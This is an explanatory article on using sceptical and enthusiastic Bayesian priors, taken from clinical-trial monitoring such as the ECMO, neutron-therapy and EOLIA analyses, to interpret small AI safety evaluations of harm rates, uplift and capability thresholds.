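# Sceptical and enthusiastic priors for interpreting AI safety evaluation results

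## Priors, posteriors and small safety evaluations

In Bayesian statistics, a prior distribution (or prior) gives a probability to each possible value of an unknown quantity before anyone has seen the new data. The choice of prior matters most when there are few data, so clinical statisticians sometimes analyse a trial twice. They use a sceptical prior, which represents someone who doubts that the treatment works, and then an enthusiastic prior, which represents someone who expects it to work. This method dates from 1994. It also applies to safety evaluations of AI systems, where evidence is often limited and readers may disagree before they see it.

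### What a safety evaluation measures

An AI safety evaluation tests whether a model produces harmful outputs, or whether it would help a person do harm. In the simplest kind, evaluators send a language model a set of prompts, score each reply and report the harm rate, which is the share of prompts that drew a harmful reply. In another kind, some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it. The difference in their performance is the model's uplift. Developers often run several kinds together. For biological risk, Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview covers uplift trials, automated tests and red teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous help.

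A safety claim based on an evaluation result, such as "the harm rate is below 0.5%", covers every prompt of the relevant kind that the model might receive, but the evaluators saw only a sample. *evalci* (2026), the paper behind a software library for comparing models, therefore treats an evaluation as an experiment that yields "a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity". The amount of noise depends largely on the number of observations, which is often small in safety work.

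Safety evaluations rarely have many human participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the largest public trial of its kind, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that model the making of a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed the core sequence, against five of the 76 who had only the internet. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting success by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and some had ten participants or fewer. Studies that need no laboratory can also be small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had one group of 10 people and another of 47, and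 each member of the larger group typically completed a single task. In its *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which examines the chemical and biological assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, the outside reviewer MCNAIR urges Anthropic to scale up its human-run evaluations.

Prompts cost less than people, but experts still have to write good ones and score the replies. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a paper on error bars for language-model evaluations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) observe that specialised test sets now often hold only tens to hundreds of items per task because high-quality labels are expensive. One of their examples is a set of 510 legal contracts, which law students and attorneys annotated at an estimated cost of $2 million.

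The problem is worse for rare events, because even a large evaluation can contain almost no information about them. If a model gives a harmful reply to one prompt in a thousand, an evaluation of 500 prompts will produce no harmful replies about 61% of the time.

### Updating a harm rate

Bayes' theorem is the rule for combining a prior with data. Write $\theta$ for the unknown harm rate. Then

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\; p(\theta)}{p(\text{data})}.$$

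On the right, $p(\theta)$ is the prior, and $p(\text{data} \mid \theta)$ is the likelihood, which is the probability of these data if the harm rate were $\theta$. If evaluators send 20 prompts, the probability of getting exactly one harmful reply is 38% if the true harm rate is 5%, and 6% if it is 20%. One harmful reply therefore favours 5% over 20% by a factor of between six and seven, and Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds of 5% against 20% by that factor. The denominator only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The left-hand side is the posterior distribution, or posterior, which gives the probabilities of the possible harm rates after the data have been observed.

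For a harm rate the arithmetic is unusually easy if the prior belongs to the Beta family. A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution has a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, and its mean is $a/(a+b)$. The likelihood of *k* harmful replies in *n* independent prompts is proportional to $\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution:

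$$\text{Beta}(a,\,b) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{Beta}(a+k,\; b+n-k).$$

The evaluator adds the number of harmful replies to *a* and the number of harmless ones to *b*. The two parameters therefore act as pseudo-counts, as though the reader had already seen *a* harmful and *b* harmless replies. Ji (2026) sets out this interpretation for medical trials in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*. The sum *a* + *b* is the prior's effective sample size (ESS), the number of observations the prior is equivalent to.

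The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every harm rate from 0% to 100% as equally probable and has an ESS of only 2. It is a common reference prior, meaning one intended to add as little information as possible. After one harmful reply in 20 prompts, the posterior is Beta(2, 20), with a mean of 2/22, or 9.1%. The middle 95% of the posterior, from 1.2% to 23.8%, is a 95% credible interval, which means that, given the prior and the data, the harm rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it. As Ji explains, the 95% in the more familiar confidence interval describes the procedure, which would capture the true value in 95% of many repetitions. It does not give the probability that the true value lies in the one interval at hand.

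A posterior also gives the probability that a safety claim is true. If the claim is that the harm rate is below 10%, the evaluator adds up the posterior probability of all the values below 10%. With the uniform prior and one harm in 20, this probability is 64%.

### Two readers of one evaluation

Two people can start from different priors for the same evaluation because they have different experience of such models. The first has watched a similar model give 4 harmful replies to 20 prompts and sees no reason to expect better from this one, so her prior is Beta(4, 16), with a mean of 20%. The second has watched an earlier version of this model give 1 harmful reply to 20 prompts, so his prior is Beta(1, 19), with a mean of 5%. Neither is unreasonable, and each prior has an ESS of 20. The claim at stake is that the model is safe enough. She doubts it, so hers is the sceptical prior and his is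 the enthusiastic one.

Before seeing the new data, the sceptic gives the claim "the harm rate is below 10%" a probability of 11%, and the enthusiast gives it 86%. After one harm in 20 trials, her posterior is Beta(5, 35) and his is Beta(2, 38). Her probability rises to 35%, so she still thinks the claim is more likely false than true, while his rises to 91%. They would make opposite decisions about the model even though they agree on the data and the arithmetic.

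Larger evaluations with the same observed rate of 5% bring them together:

| Data | Her estimate of the harm rate | His estimate | Her probability that the rate is below 10% | His probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 5% | 11% | 86% |
| 1 harm in 20 | 12.5% | 5% | 35% | 91% |
| 5 harms in 100 | 7.5% | 5% | 85% | 98% |
| 10 harms in 200 | 6.4% | 5% | 98% | 99.7% |

The estimates here are posterior means. Each is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate, with weights proportional to the prior's effective sample size (ESS) and the number of prompts, *n*. Her prior has an ESS of 20, so it gets half the weight at 20 prompts, a sixth at 100 and an eleventh at 200.

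The effect of an evaluation therefore depends on its size relative to the strength of the prior. If the ESS of her prior had been 2,000, the 200 prompts would have had a weight of only one eleventh, and her estimate would barely have changed. Agreement also depends on both readers accepting the prompts as independent and representative of the model's use. If one reader thinks the prompts were too easy, more prompts of the same kind will not settle the argument.

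### Standard error bars in small evaluations

Most evaluators do none of this. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. Those who do report an error bar usually take it from the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent observations follows an approximately normal distribution, the bell curve. For an observed rate $\hat\theta$ the resulting 95% interval is

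$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/n}.$$

With one harm in 20 prompts, the formula gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end, which is the one that matters for safety, is nine percentage points below the 23.8% that the uniform prior gave. With no harms, the formula fails because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, as if the evaluators had proved the model harmless. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns that two other common methods, the Student interval and the ordinary bootstrap (which resamples the observed data), can also produce an interval that is a single point.

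Bowyer and colleagues measured how badly the CLT interval performs in general. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), making 80,000 evaluations. They then built intervals by several methods and recorded their coverage, the proportion that contained the true rate, which should be about 95% for a sound 95% method. Coverage for the CLT intervals was well below 95% at the small sizes and only 92.5% even with 100 items. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. Bayesian intervals from a uniform prior came close to their stated level at every size, as did the Wilson interval, an older formula that uses no prior and stays between 0 and 1.

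The pattern held in harder settings. When questions came in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage across sample sizes. CLT intervals also under-covered in comparisons of two models. Bowyer and colleagues recommend against the CLT for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, but give no exact cut-off because the number needed depends on the case.

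The main simulations favoured the Bayesian method because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian analysis assumed. Under that condition, credible intervals have the right coverage on average by construction. The paper therefore also reports simulations with true rates drawn from other distributions. In these, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide, though less so as the data grew, and their coverage generally did not fall below that of the CLT intervals.

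For safety work, the figure of 92.5% probably overstates the CLT interval's coverage, because it averages over all rates from 0 to 1 and harm rates tend to be near zero. Arawjo's simulations used twelve rates between 2% and 98%, several of them close to the ends. In these simulations, the CLT interval contained the true rate 69% of the time with 15 items, 80% with 30 and 91% with 100. The lowest coverage for any combination of rate and sample size was 17%. If the true harm rate is 2%, an evaluation of 15 prompts has a 74% chance of finding no harm, in which case the interval shrinks to the single point zero and excludes the true rate.

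In the same simulations, the Wilson interval kept its coverage at about 95%. For comparing two models on the same items, Arawjo also found a method without a prior that had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. Reliable error bars therefore do not require a stated prior belief. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior so that the data alone determine the error bar, and they warn that a more informative prior can be arbitrary and can bias the result.

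That warning is a good reason to distrust an analysis based on one opinionated prior, particularly if the model's developer chose it. It applies less to a pair of priors on opposite sides of the claim, because the reader can then see how much of the conclusion comes from the starting belief. In the example, the woman would have reported only 35% and the man only 91%, and readers need both numbers to see that 20 prompts were too few to settle the matter.

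Analysts assess the result twice, once with a sceptical prior that reflects doubt about the safety claim and once with an enthusiastic prior that reflects belief in it. If the claim is probable under both priors, the evidence for it is strong. If it is probable only under the enthusiastic prior, the evidence is not yet strong enough to convince a sceptic.

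## How clinical trials report results under both priors

The idea of testing a result against a sceptic came out of research on newborn babies. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) is life support in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the patient's blood. In the 1980s, doctors tried it on newborns whose lungs were failing. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) describes a 1985 trial that assigned treatments at random, with the odds favouring whichever had done better so far. The second baby received conventional treatment and died. The other eleven received ECMO and survived.

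The prior matters a great deal because only one patient received conventional treatment. Under uniform priors for both survival rates, the probability that ECMO is better is 98.9%. Sokolova and colleagues then give conventional treatment a Beta(4, 16) prior, because about 20% of such babies had survived in the past, and the probability stays above 99%. Both calculations use a uniform prior for ECMO, so neither represents someone who doubts it. A doubter who gave ECMO the same Beta(4, 16) prior would also reach 98.9%, but would estimate survival on ECMO at 48%, compared with 92% under the uniform prior. The results from these twelve babies would therefore convince the doubter that ECMO helps but leave the size of the benefit very uncertain.

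*Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) describes Kass and Greenhouse's 1989 reanalysis of the ECMO data. Kass and Greenhouse tried several priors with a mean of no difference between the treatments, and imagined a "cautious reasonable sceptic" who held such a prior. This sceptic would have no strong preference for either treatment, and so would think it ethical to assign patients at random.

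Spiegelhalter and colleagues made the sceptical prior part of a general method. They argue that no single prior can represent everyone who will read a trial report, so, following Kass and Greenhouse, they recommend a "community of priors". The reference prior serves as a baseline, though it unrealistically treats enormous effects as no less probable than small ones. The clinical prior summarises either the opinions of well-informed people, often the trial's own doctors, or the results of earlier studies. The other two members are the sceptical and enthusiastic priors, which a formula derives from the trial's design and which mark the reasonable limits of opinion.

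### Deriving the two priors from the trial's design

Write $\delta$ for the true effect of the new treatment, with zero meaning no effect and positive values meaning benefit. In a survival trial, $\delta$ is usually the logarithm of the hazard ratio, which here is the death rate under the old treatment divided by the death rate under the new one. After $m$ deaths, the observed effect $x_m$ is approximately normal with mean $\delta$ and variance $\sigma^2/m$, where $\sigma^2 = 4$. If the prior is normal with mean $\delta_0$ and variance $\sigma^2/n_0$, the posterior is

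$$N\!\left(\frac{n_0\delta_0 + m x_m}{n_0+m},\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n_0+m}\right).$$

As with the harm rate, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed estimate, and $n_0$ is the prior's effective sample size. In a survival trial, $n_0$ is counted in deaths because patients who are still alive add little information.

The derivation starts with the trial's target, $\delta_A$, which is the benefit that the designers want to be able to detect. They also choose a type I error rate $\alpha$ (how often the trial would declare an effect if there were none) and a power of $1-\beta$ (how often it would detect a benefit of size $\delta_A$). If $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$, the usual formula for the required number of observations is

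$$n = \frac{\sigma^2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2}{\delta_A^2}.$$

The sceptic's prior has a mean of zero and gives only a small probability, $\gamma$, to an effect larger than the target. The target must therefore lie $z_\gamma$ prior standard deviations above zero, so $\delta_A = z_\gamma\,\sigma/\sqrt{n_0}$. Rearranging gives

$$n_0 = \frac{\sigma^2 z_\gamma^2}{\delta_A^2}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \frac{n_0}{n} = \left(\frac{z_\gamma}{z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta}\right)^2.$$

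Both $\sigma$ and $\delta_A$ cancel, so with $\alpha = 0.05$, 90% power and $\gamma = 0.05$, the ratio is $(1.645/3.242)^2 = 0.257$. The sceptical prior is therefore equivalent to having already observed about a quarter of the trial's data and found no difference between the arms.

The enthusiast's prior has the same variance but a mean of $\delta_A$. By symmetry, it gives probability $\gamma$ to an effect below zero. Before the trial, the enthusiast is 95% sure that the treatment has some benefit. The sceptic is 50% sure, so leans towards neither benefit nor harm, and doubts only that the effect is large. This makes the 1994 sceptic milder than the woman in the harm-rate example, who gave the safety claim a probability of only 11%.

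The formula depends on a realistic target. If the designers double $\delta_A$, both the required number of deaths and the sceptic's $n_0$ fall to a quarter, so an inflated target makes the trial smaller and the sceptic easier to convince. Spiegelhalter and colleagues acknowledge this and add that unrealistically large targets are common. In the discussion printed with the paper, Deborah Ashby welcomed the two priors as yardsticks but pointed out that they depend on a conventional trial design, and asked what to use without one. Her question applies to any AI evaluation whose number of prompts is set by budget, because it has no target to put into the formula.

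### When to stop a trial

From the start, the two priors had a practical use in deciding when to stop a trial. Most large trials have a monitoring committee that reviews the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping early. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe the prior as an adversary whom the data must disillusion before the experiment can end. They advise the committee to ask whether the data would persuade the sceptic if the new treatment seems to work, or the enthusiast if it seems to make little or no difference.

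The reasoning is that a trial exists to change what doctors do. Fayers, Ashby and Parmar (1997), in *Bayesian Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, warn that if a trial stops early on a good *p*-value, unconvinced doctors may keep treating patients as before. Their tutorial uses the design of a real trial of chemotherapy before surgery for oesophageal cancer. About 20% of patients were expected to survive two years with surgery alone, and the target with chemotherapy was 30%. That improvement corresponds to a log hazard ratio of $\log(\log 0.20/\log 0.30) = 0.290$. Dividing it by 1.645 gives a prior standard deviation of 0.176, so each prior carries as much information as $4/0.176^2 = 129$ deaths.

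The real interim results were confidential, so Fayers and colleagues invented three sets. They considered a gain of five percentage points in survival enough to justify a toxic and expensive treatment. The table gives the probability that the gain exceeds five points.

| Invented deaths (surgery alone / with chemotherapy) | Reference prior | Sceptical prior | Enthusiastic prior | Recommendation |
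|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 95% | 68% | 96% | Continue |
| 120 / 80 | 99% | 91% | 99% | Stop, the treatment works |
| 153 / 147 | 17% | 11% | 36% | Stop, little chance of a worthwhile gain |

The observed hazard ratio is the same in the top two rows, but doubling the number of deaths raises the sceptic's probability of a worthwhile gain from 68% to 91%. That is just above the 90% threshold that Fayers and colleagues suggest for a worthwhile gain; for any gain at all, they suggest 95%. They give no matching threshold for the enthusiast, and the recommendation in the bottom row is more of a judgement call. An enthusiast who still sees a 36% chance of a worthwhile gain might reasonably want to continue. The case for stopping is stronger for the original ten-point target, which even the enthusiast gives only a 3.5% chance.

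A committee that looks repeatedly has more chances to be fooled. If analysts test at the 5% level at five equally spaced points, they will declare an effect in about 14% of trials of a useless treatment. The sceptical prior reduces this risk. Suppose the trial stops as soon as the sceptic's 95% credible interval excludes zero. From the posterior formula, that happens when the observed effect is more than

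$$1.96\sqrt{1+n_0/m}$$

standard errors from zero. Early in the trial $m$ is small and the bar is high. With five looks and an $n_0$ equal to 27% of the planned trial, the bar starts at 3.0 standard errors and comes down to 2.2 by the final look.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues call $n_0$, as a fraction of the planned trial size, the sceptic's handicap. They list the handicap that keeps the overall type I error rate at 5%: zero for a single analysis, 0.16 for two, 0.22 for three, 0.27 for five and 0.33 for ten. The design formula gave 0.257 without accounting for repeated analyses, but this is about right for four or five of them. Fayers and colleagues note that the resulting stopping rule falls between two standard non-Bayesian ones, the Pocock rule, which uses the same threshold at every analysis, and the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which is extremely strict early on.

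Stuart Pocock, who devised the first of these rules, objected in the printed discussion, asking how Bayesian inference would restrain an enthusiast who analysed the data every day in search of a difference. The handicap partly answers him. It rises slowly with the number of looks, so a somewhat more sceptical prior can allow for more of them, but the committee has to fix that prior beforehand, and the reference and enthusiastic priors don't protect against repeated looks. AI evaluators may be tempted in the same way if they score replies as they arrive and can stop when the harm rate looks low.

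Spiegelhalter and colleagues defend the sceptical prior's caution by arguing that many, perhaps most, new treatments turn out not to work. They concede that the prior could be needlessly conservative in a field where most treatments did work.

### Neutron therapy and two drug trials

The main worked example in the 1994 paper is a British trial that compared high-energy neutron therapy with conventional photon radiotherapy for pelvic cancers. In March 1988, before any results had been disclosed, interviewers questioned ten clinicians and physicists who knew the treatment. On average, they would want neutrons to raise one-year survival from 50% to 61.5% before recommending them as routine treatment, which corresponds to a log hazard ratio of 0.355. Spiegelhalter and colleagues call the values from zero to 0.355 the range of equivalence, within which neither treatment is clearly preferable.

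The experts gave a 28% probability that neutrons were worse than photons, a 26% probability that they were better by a worthwhile amount, and a 46% probability that the difference lay in between. A normal prior with a mean of 0.169, carrying as much information as a trial with 48 deaths, approximates these opinions. Earlier randomised trials favoured photons, and combining them gave a prior with a mean of −0.569, equivalent to 138 deaths. This second prior calls for some caution because the trials had used different dosage regimens. Neither prior came from the design formula, but the one from the experts happened to be enthusiastic and the one from the trials sceptical.

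By the interim analysis, 59 of the 151 patients had died, and the observed log hazard ratio was −0.416, in favour of photons. Combining this with the experts' prior gives a posterior mean of

$$\frac{48 \times 0.169 + 59 \times (-0.416)}{48+59} = -0.154.$$

The probability that neutrons were worse rose from 28% to 79%, and the probability of a worthwhile benefit fell from 26% to 0.4%. Under the prior from earlier trials, the posterior mean was −0.523 and a worthwhile benefit was practically impossible. The monitoring committee ratified the investigators' decision to stop recruiting. This is strong evidence by the method's standard, because the people who had expected the most from neutrons would have had to abandon them. They had also stated their expectations before seeing the results, and the result was only mildly surprising under their prior, according to a test of conflict between prior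 and data in the same paper.

The paper also reanalyses a bowel cancer trial using sceptical and enthusiastic priors, with less clear-cut results. Patients received either the drugs levamisole and fluorouracil after surgery or no drug treatment. After 192 deaths, the observed log hazard ratio was 0.40 in favour of the drugs. Other researchers had suggested that only a log hazard ratio above 0.29, equivalent to about a 25% cut in the death rate, would justify the drugs' toxicity and expense. Each prior carried as much weight as data from 120 deaths. Under the sceptical prior, the probability of some benefit was 98.5%, but the probability of a worthwhile benefit was only 35%, compared with 74% under the enthusiastic prior. Spiegelhalter and colleagues conclude that the trial might have continued, and mention that European doctors had not adopted the treatment. A report that a result "convinces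 the sceptic" is incomplete unless it states the claim, because the same data can convince a sceptic that a treatment has some benefit but not that the benefit is worthwhile.

Misonidazole, a drug intended to make radiotherapy more effective, illustrates the rule in the other direction. It caused nerve damage, so clinicians wanted a large benefit in return. In the head and neck cancer trial, after 108 patients' tumours had recurred or progressed, the probability of that benefit was only 1.6% even under the enthusiastic prior. The UK's Medical Research Council had stopped the trial at this point without any Bayesian analysis.

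### Asking clinicians for their priors

Researchers have to ask doctors what they believe, because a formula cannot show it. For a trial of CHART, a schedule of small, frequent doses of radiotherapy, nine clinicians filled in a questionnaire about head and neck cancer. About 45% of patients on standard treatment were expected to be alive and free of disease after two years. Each clinician assigned probabilities to possible changes in that figure with CHART, from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 30.

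The clinicians' answers differed widely. Two gave ranges that did not overlap, one was confident of a narrow range, and another spread belief across almost the whole scale. Spiegelhalter and colleagues averaged the nine distributions, interval by interval. The result had a median improvement of 11 points and an 8% probability of harm. On the log hazard scale, this is a normal prior with a mean of 0.32, carrying as much information as 77 events. The designers' target was a 15-point improvement, so the clinicians' average prior was less optimistic than a formal enthusiastic prior would have been.

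The clinicians also stated how much improvement they would want before switching to CHART. Their average range of equivalence was 10 to 13 points. The group prior put 45% of its probability below this range and 40% above it. Spiegelhalter and colleagues treat this near balance as an ethical basis for randomising patients.

A. P. Grieve, who opened the discussion of the paper, disliked the average of the nine clinicians' opinions. He thought it resembled only the most diffuse of them, and he would have used the two clinicians who disagreed completely as the sceptic and the enthusiast. Both priors would then be views that somebody held, but the result would depend on which nine people received the questionnaire, since a tenth might have been more extreme than either.

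*Prospective application of Bayesian monitoring and analysis in an 'open' randomized clinical trial* (Vail, Hornbuckle and colleagues, 2001) describes a large trial that released its interim results to the investigators. Clinicians' opinions varied so much that the team abandoned priors based on them and monitored the trial with standard sceptical and enthusiastic priors instead. The team regularly reported the priors, data and posteriors to both the monitoring committee and the investigators.

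Two CHART trials, one for head and neck cancer and one for lung cancer, also tested the stopping rule as they ran. Parmar, Griffiths and colleagues report in *Monitoring of large randomised clinical trials* that the organisers used clinicians' opinions to form a sceptical and an enthusiastic prior, and that the monitoring committee reviewed the results against both every year. Each time, the committee judged that the data would not change the minds of either sceptics or enthusiasts, and both trials stayed open as planned. A conventional rule based on *p*-values would probably have stopped the lung cancer trial. However, if CHART was the better treatment, every additional month of the trial assigned more patients to the worse one.

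### The EOLIA trial under several priors

ECMO was in dispute again in 2018, this time for adults. The EOLIA trial enrolled 249 patients with very severe acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. Within 60 days, 35% of the patients assigned to early ECMO died, compared with 46% of those assigned to ordinary ventilation, with ECMO only as a rescue. The trial stopped early for futility, and its *p*-value was 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. One editorial concluded that routine ECMO was not superior to rescue ECMO, and another concluded that ECMO probably had some benefit.

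Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018) reanalysed data from the EOLIA trial under a range of priors in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome and Posterior Probability*. Their strongly sceptical prior was equivalent to a trial of 264 patients that had found no effect. Their moderately enthusiastic prior was equivalent to a trial of the same size that had found a relative risk of 0.78, so the risk of death with ECMO was 78% of the risk without it. They also built a prior from earlier ECMO studies. EOLIA's designers had hoped for a relative risk of 0.67, which would cut the risk of death by one third.

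| Prior | Estimated relative risk | Probability of any reduction in deaths | Probability of a reduction of at least 2 percentage points | Probability of a relative risk below 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally informative | 0.78 | 96% | 92% | 18% |
| Strongly sceptical | 0.88 | 88% | 78% | 0% |
| Moderately enthusiastic | 0.78 | 99% | 97% | 8% |
| Earlier ECMO studies | 0.71 | 99% | 98% | 48% |

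Early ECMO probably saves some lives under every prior, but a one-third cut in deaths is not probable under any of them. The table also lets readers consider the two editorials' disagreement without deciding whether a p-value of 0.09 is small enough. Goligher and colleagues also checked how much the result depended on the earlier studies, some of which were not randomised. The probability of some benefit exceeded 90% even after they cut the weight of those studies by 90%.

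The sceptical prior is worth 264 patients, more than the trial's own 249, so this sceptic is far harder to persuade than one with the 1994 handicap of a quarter of the planned trial. Reaching 88% from that prior is impressive, but it is still short of the 95% that Fayers and colleagues would require before stopping a trial for benefit, so by their standard EOLIA did not convince this sceptic. The enthusiast gives a cut of one third a lower probability than the minimally informative prior does (8% against 18%), because this enthusiast expected a moderate benefit and was fairly sure of it. An enthusiastic prior favours the effect it was built around, so it can lower the probability of a larger one.

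Goligher and colleagues chose their priors after the trial had reported, and they state that the analysis was neither planned nor registered. In 1994, Pocock said of an analysis of his own that creating the prior after the data "might be deemed 'cheating'". Using a wide range of priors makes cheating harder, because analysts must also show results under priors that suit them less. But they still decide how sceptical the sceptical prior is, and the 88% would have been lower under one that carried as much information as 1,000 patients.

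### What trials publish in practice

The 1994 paper recommends that the results section of a trial report give the usual estimates and standard errors, without opinion. A separate interpretation section should state where each prior came from, show how the conclusions change with the prior, and give the posterior probabilities that the effect lies below, within and above the range of equivalence. Pocock supported the separation but found multiple priors cumbersome, and he expected busy statisticians to save Bayesian methods for "special occasions".

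He was largely right about the pair of priors. *Bayesian analysis in confirmatory clinical trials* (Turner, Tweed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 late-stage trials published from 2019 to 2024 whose main analysis was Bayesian. The yearly number rose from 7 to 15. Among the 57 trials that described their priors clearly enough, 75% used only vague or weakly informative ones. Only two of the 69 used a sceptical prior for the treatment effect. Most investigators had chosen Bayesian methods to state direct probabilities or to make the design more flexible. The review excludes secondary analyses such as the one of EOLIA, so it misses some analyses that might use sceptical and enthusiastic priors together.

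Repeating an analysis under a different prior was also rare, although Turner and colleagues recommend it and the US drug regulator asks for it in its 2026 draft guidance. Of the 15 trials with at least one informative prior, four reported results under a different prior. Three of these used vague priors, and one used a second informative prior.

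## Stating the safety claim and counting the evidence for it

Before anyone chooses a prior, evaluators must state the safety claim precisely enough for data to count against it and work out how many independent observations their results contain. Convention settles most of this in a drug trial, where the claim is that the treatment helps and each patient is one observation, but AI evaluators have few such conventions.

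### The claim decides who the sceptic is

Safety evaluations usually serve one of four claims, and each has a different sceptic.

| Claim | The sceptic starts by believing that | The enthusiast starts by believing that |
|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below 0.5% | The rate is probably above 0.5% | The rate is probably well below 0.5% |
| The new model is safer than the old one | The two are about equally safe | The new one is clearly safer |
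| The model gives no material uplift | It gives a dangerous amount of uplift | It makes little or no difference |
| The model has a dangerous capability | It lacks the capability | It has the capability |

Only the comparison between two models is like a drug trial, where a sceptic starts by expecting no difference. Even that expectation can be too favourable to the new model, because new models are sometimes worse. Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), this model gave harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.

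A drug sceptic centres the prior on zero because the drug's makers claim an effect. A developer who claims "no material uplift" is claiming that there is no effect worth worrying about, so a sceptic of that claim has to centre the prior on a dangerous uplift rather than on zero. Suppose evaluators call an uplift material if the model raises people's success rate by at least five percentage points, and suppose the prior has a standard deviation of ten points. A prior centred on zero gives the developer's claim a probability of 69% before the study begins, compared with 16% for a prior centred on an uplift of 15 points.

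Suppose a trial with about 50 people in each group, half of whom succeed, finds no difference. Its standard error is about ten points, so each posterior mean lies halfway between the prior mean and zero. The probability of the claim rises to 76% under the zero-centred prior and to 36% under the other. An analyst who copied the zero-centred prior from a medical trial would report that even a sceptic should give the claim a 76% probability, although nearly all of that probability came from the prior.

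Two models can get the same evaluation results even if their true success rates differ. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, suggests treating two models as equivalent if the 95% posterior interval for one lies inside the interval for the other. If each model succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts, the intervals coincide and the models count as equivalent. With uniform priors, however, the true success rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. To support a claim of no material uplift, evaluators should instead report the probability that the uplift is smaller than the stated threshold.

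Whether a prior is sceptical depends on the claim. Someone who doubts that a model could help to build a weapon is a sceptic about the claim that a dangerous capability is present and an enthusiast about the claim of "no material uplift".

The claims also need different amounts of evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that evaluators need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the chance is only 23%. But if a model gives no harmful replies to those 520 requests, its harm rate is probably below 1%. A single success can be enough to show that a model has a capability. If a procedure would produce a false finding with probability $\varepsilon$, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by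 about $1/\varepsilon$, or 20 when $\varepsilon$ is 5%. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence against the capability, since a more skilled tester might succeed.

### Choosing the threshold and the required probability

A success criterion turns the claim into a rule. For a harm rate $\theta$, the evaluators accept the claim if

$$P(\theta < a \mid \text{data}) > c,$$

where $a$ is the highest acceptable harm rate (unrelated to the *a* in a Beta distribution) and $c$ is the posterior probability they require. They fix both before they see any results.

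The threshold $a$ should come from the consequences of the harm. If users send 200,000 requests of the relevant kind each year, a rate of 0.5% means 1,000 harmful replies, and people can argue about whether that is tolerable. For uplift, $a$ is the smallest gain that would be dangerous. It corresponds to the benefit the clinicians in the neutron trial wanted to see before changing their practice.

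Developers do not always say which result would cross a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the system card for a later Anthropic model and agrees that the model does not reach the company's second threshold for biological weapons, but he asks what kind of higher number would have triggered it. In one exercise described there, no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a stated cutoff, readers cannot tell whether a 4 would have changed the decision, and a sceptic and an enthusiast have no definite claim to disagree about.

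A score can fall very close to a threshold. In Anthropic's September card, a score above 0.80 on the long virology tasks counts as notable, and the model scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other. Luettgau and colleagues discuss this problem using an invented threshold of 25%. A rule based only on the observed score would classify 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky, though few people would. The posterior probability that the true score is above the threshold changes smoothly as the observed score rises. Under a reference prior, that probability is only slightly above 50% when the observed score is just above the threshold.

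The required probability $c$ depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $L$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and let $P$ be the posterior probability that the model is safe enough. In units of one needless delay, releasing the model has an expected cost of $(1-P)L$, and holding it back has an expected cost of $P$. Release is cheaper when

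$$P > \frac{L}{1+L},$$

so the right-hand side is $c$. Equal costs give 50%, a ratio of 19 gives 95%, and a ratio of 99 gives 99%. Kaur derives the same rule in terms of odds, with the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as costly as a delay.

The costs determine $c$, and a reader's beliefs determine the prior. In the earlier example, the woman started at 11% and the man at 86%. If both accept a cost ratio of 19, both need a 95% probability that the claim is true, so the data must multiply its odds by about 150 for her and about three for him. Ten harms in 200 prompts brought her to 98%, so the data were enough for both. A ratio of 99 would require 99%, and she would still refuse.

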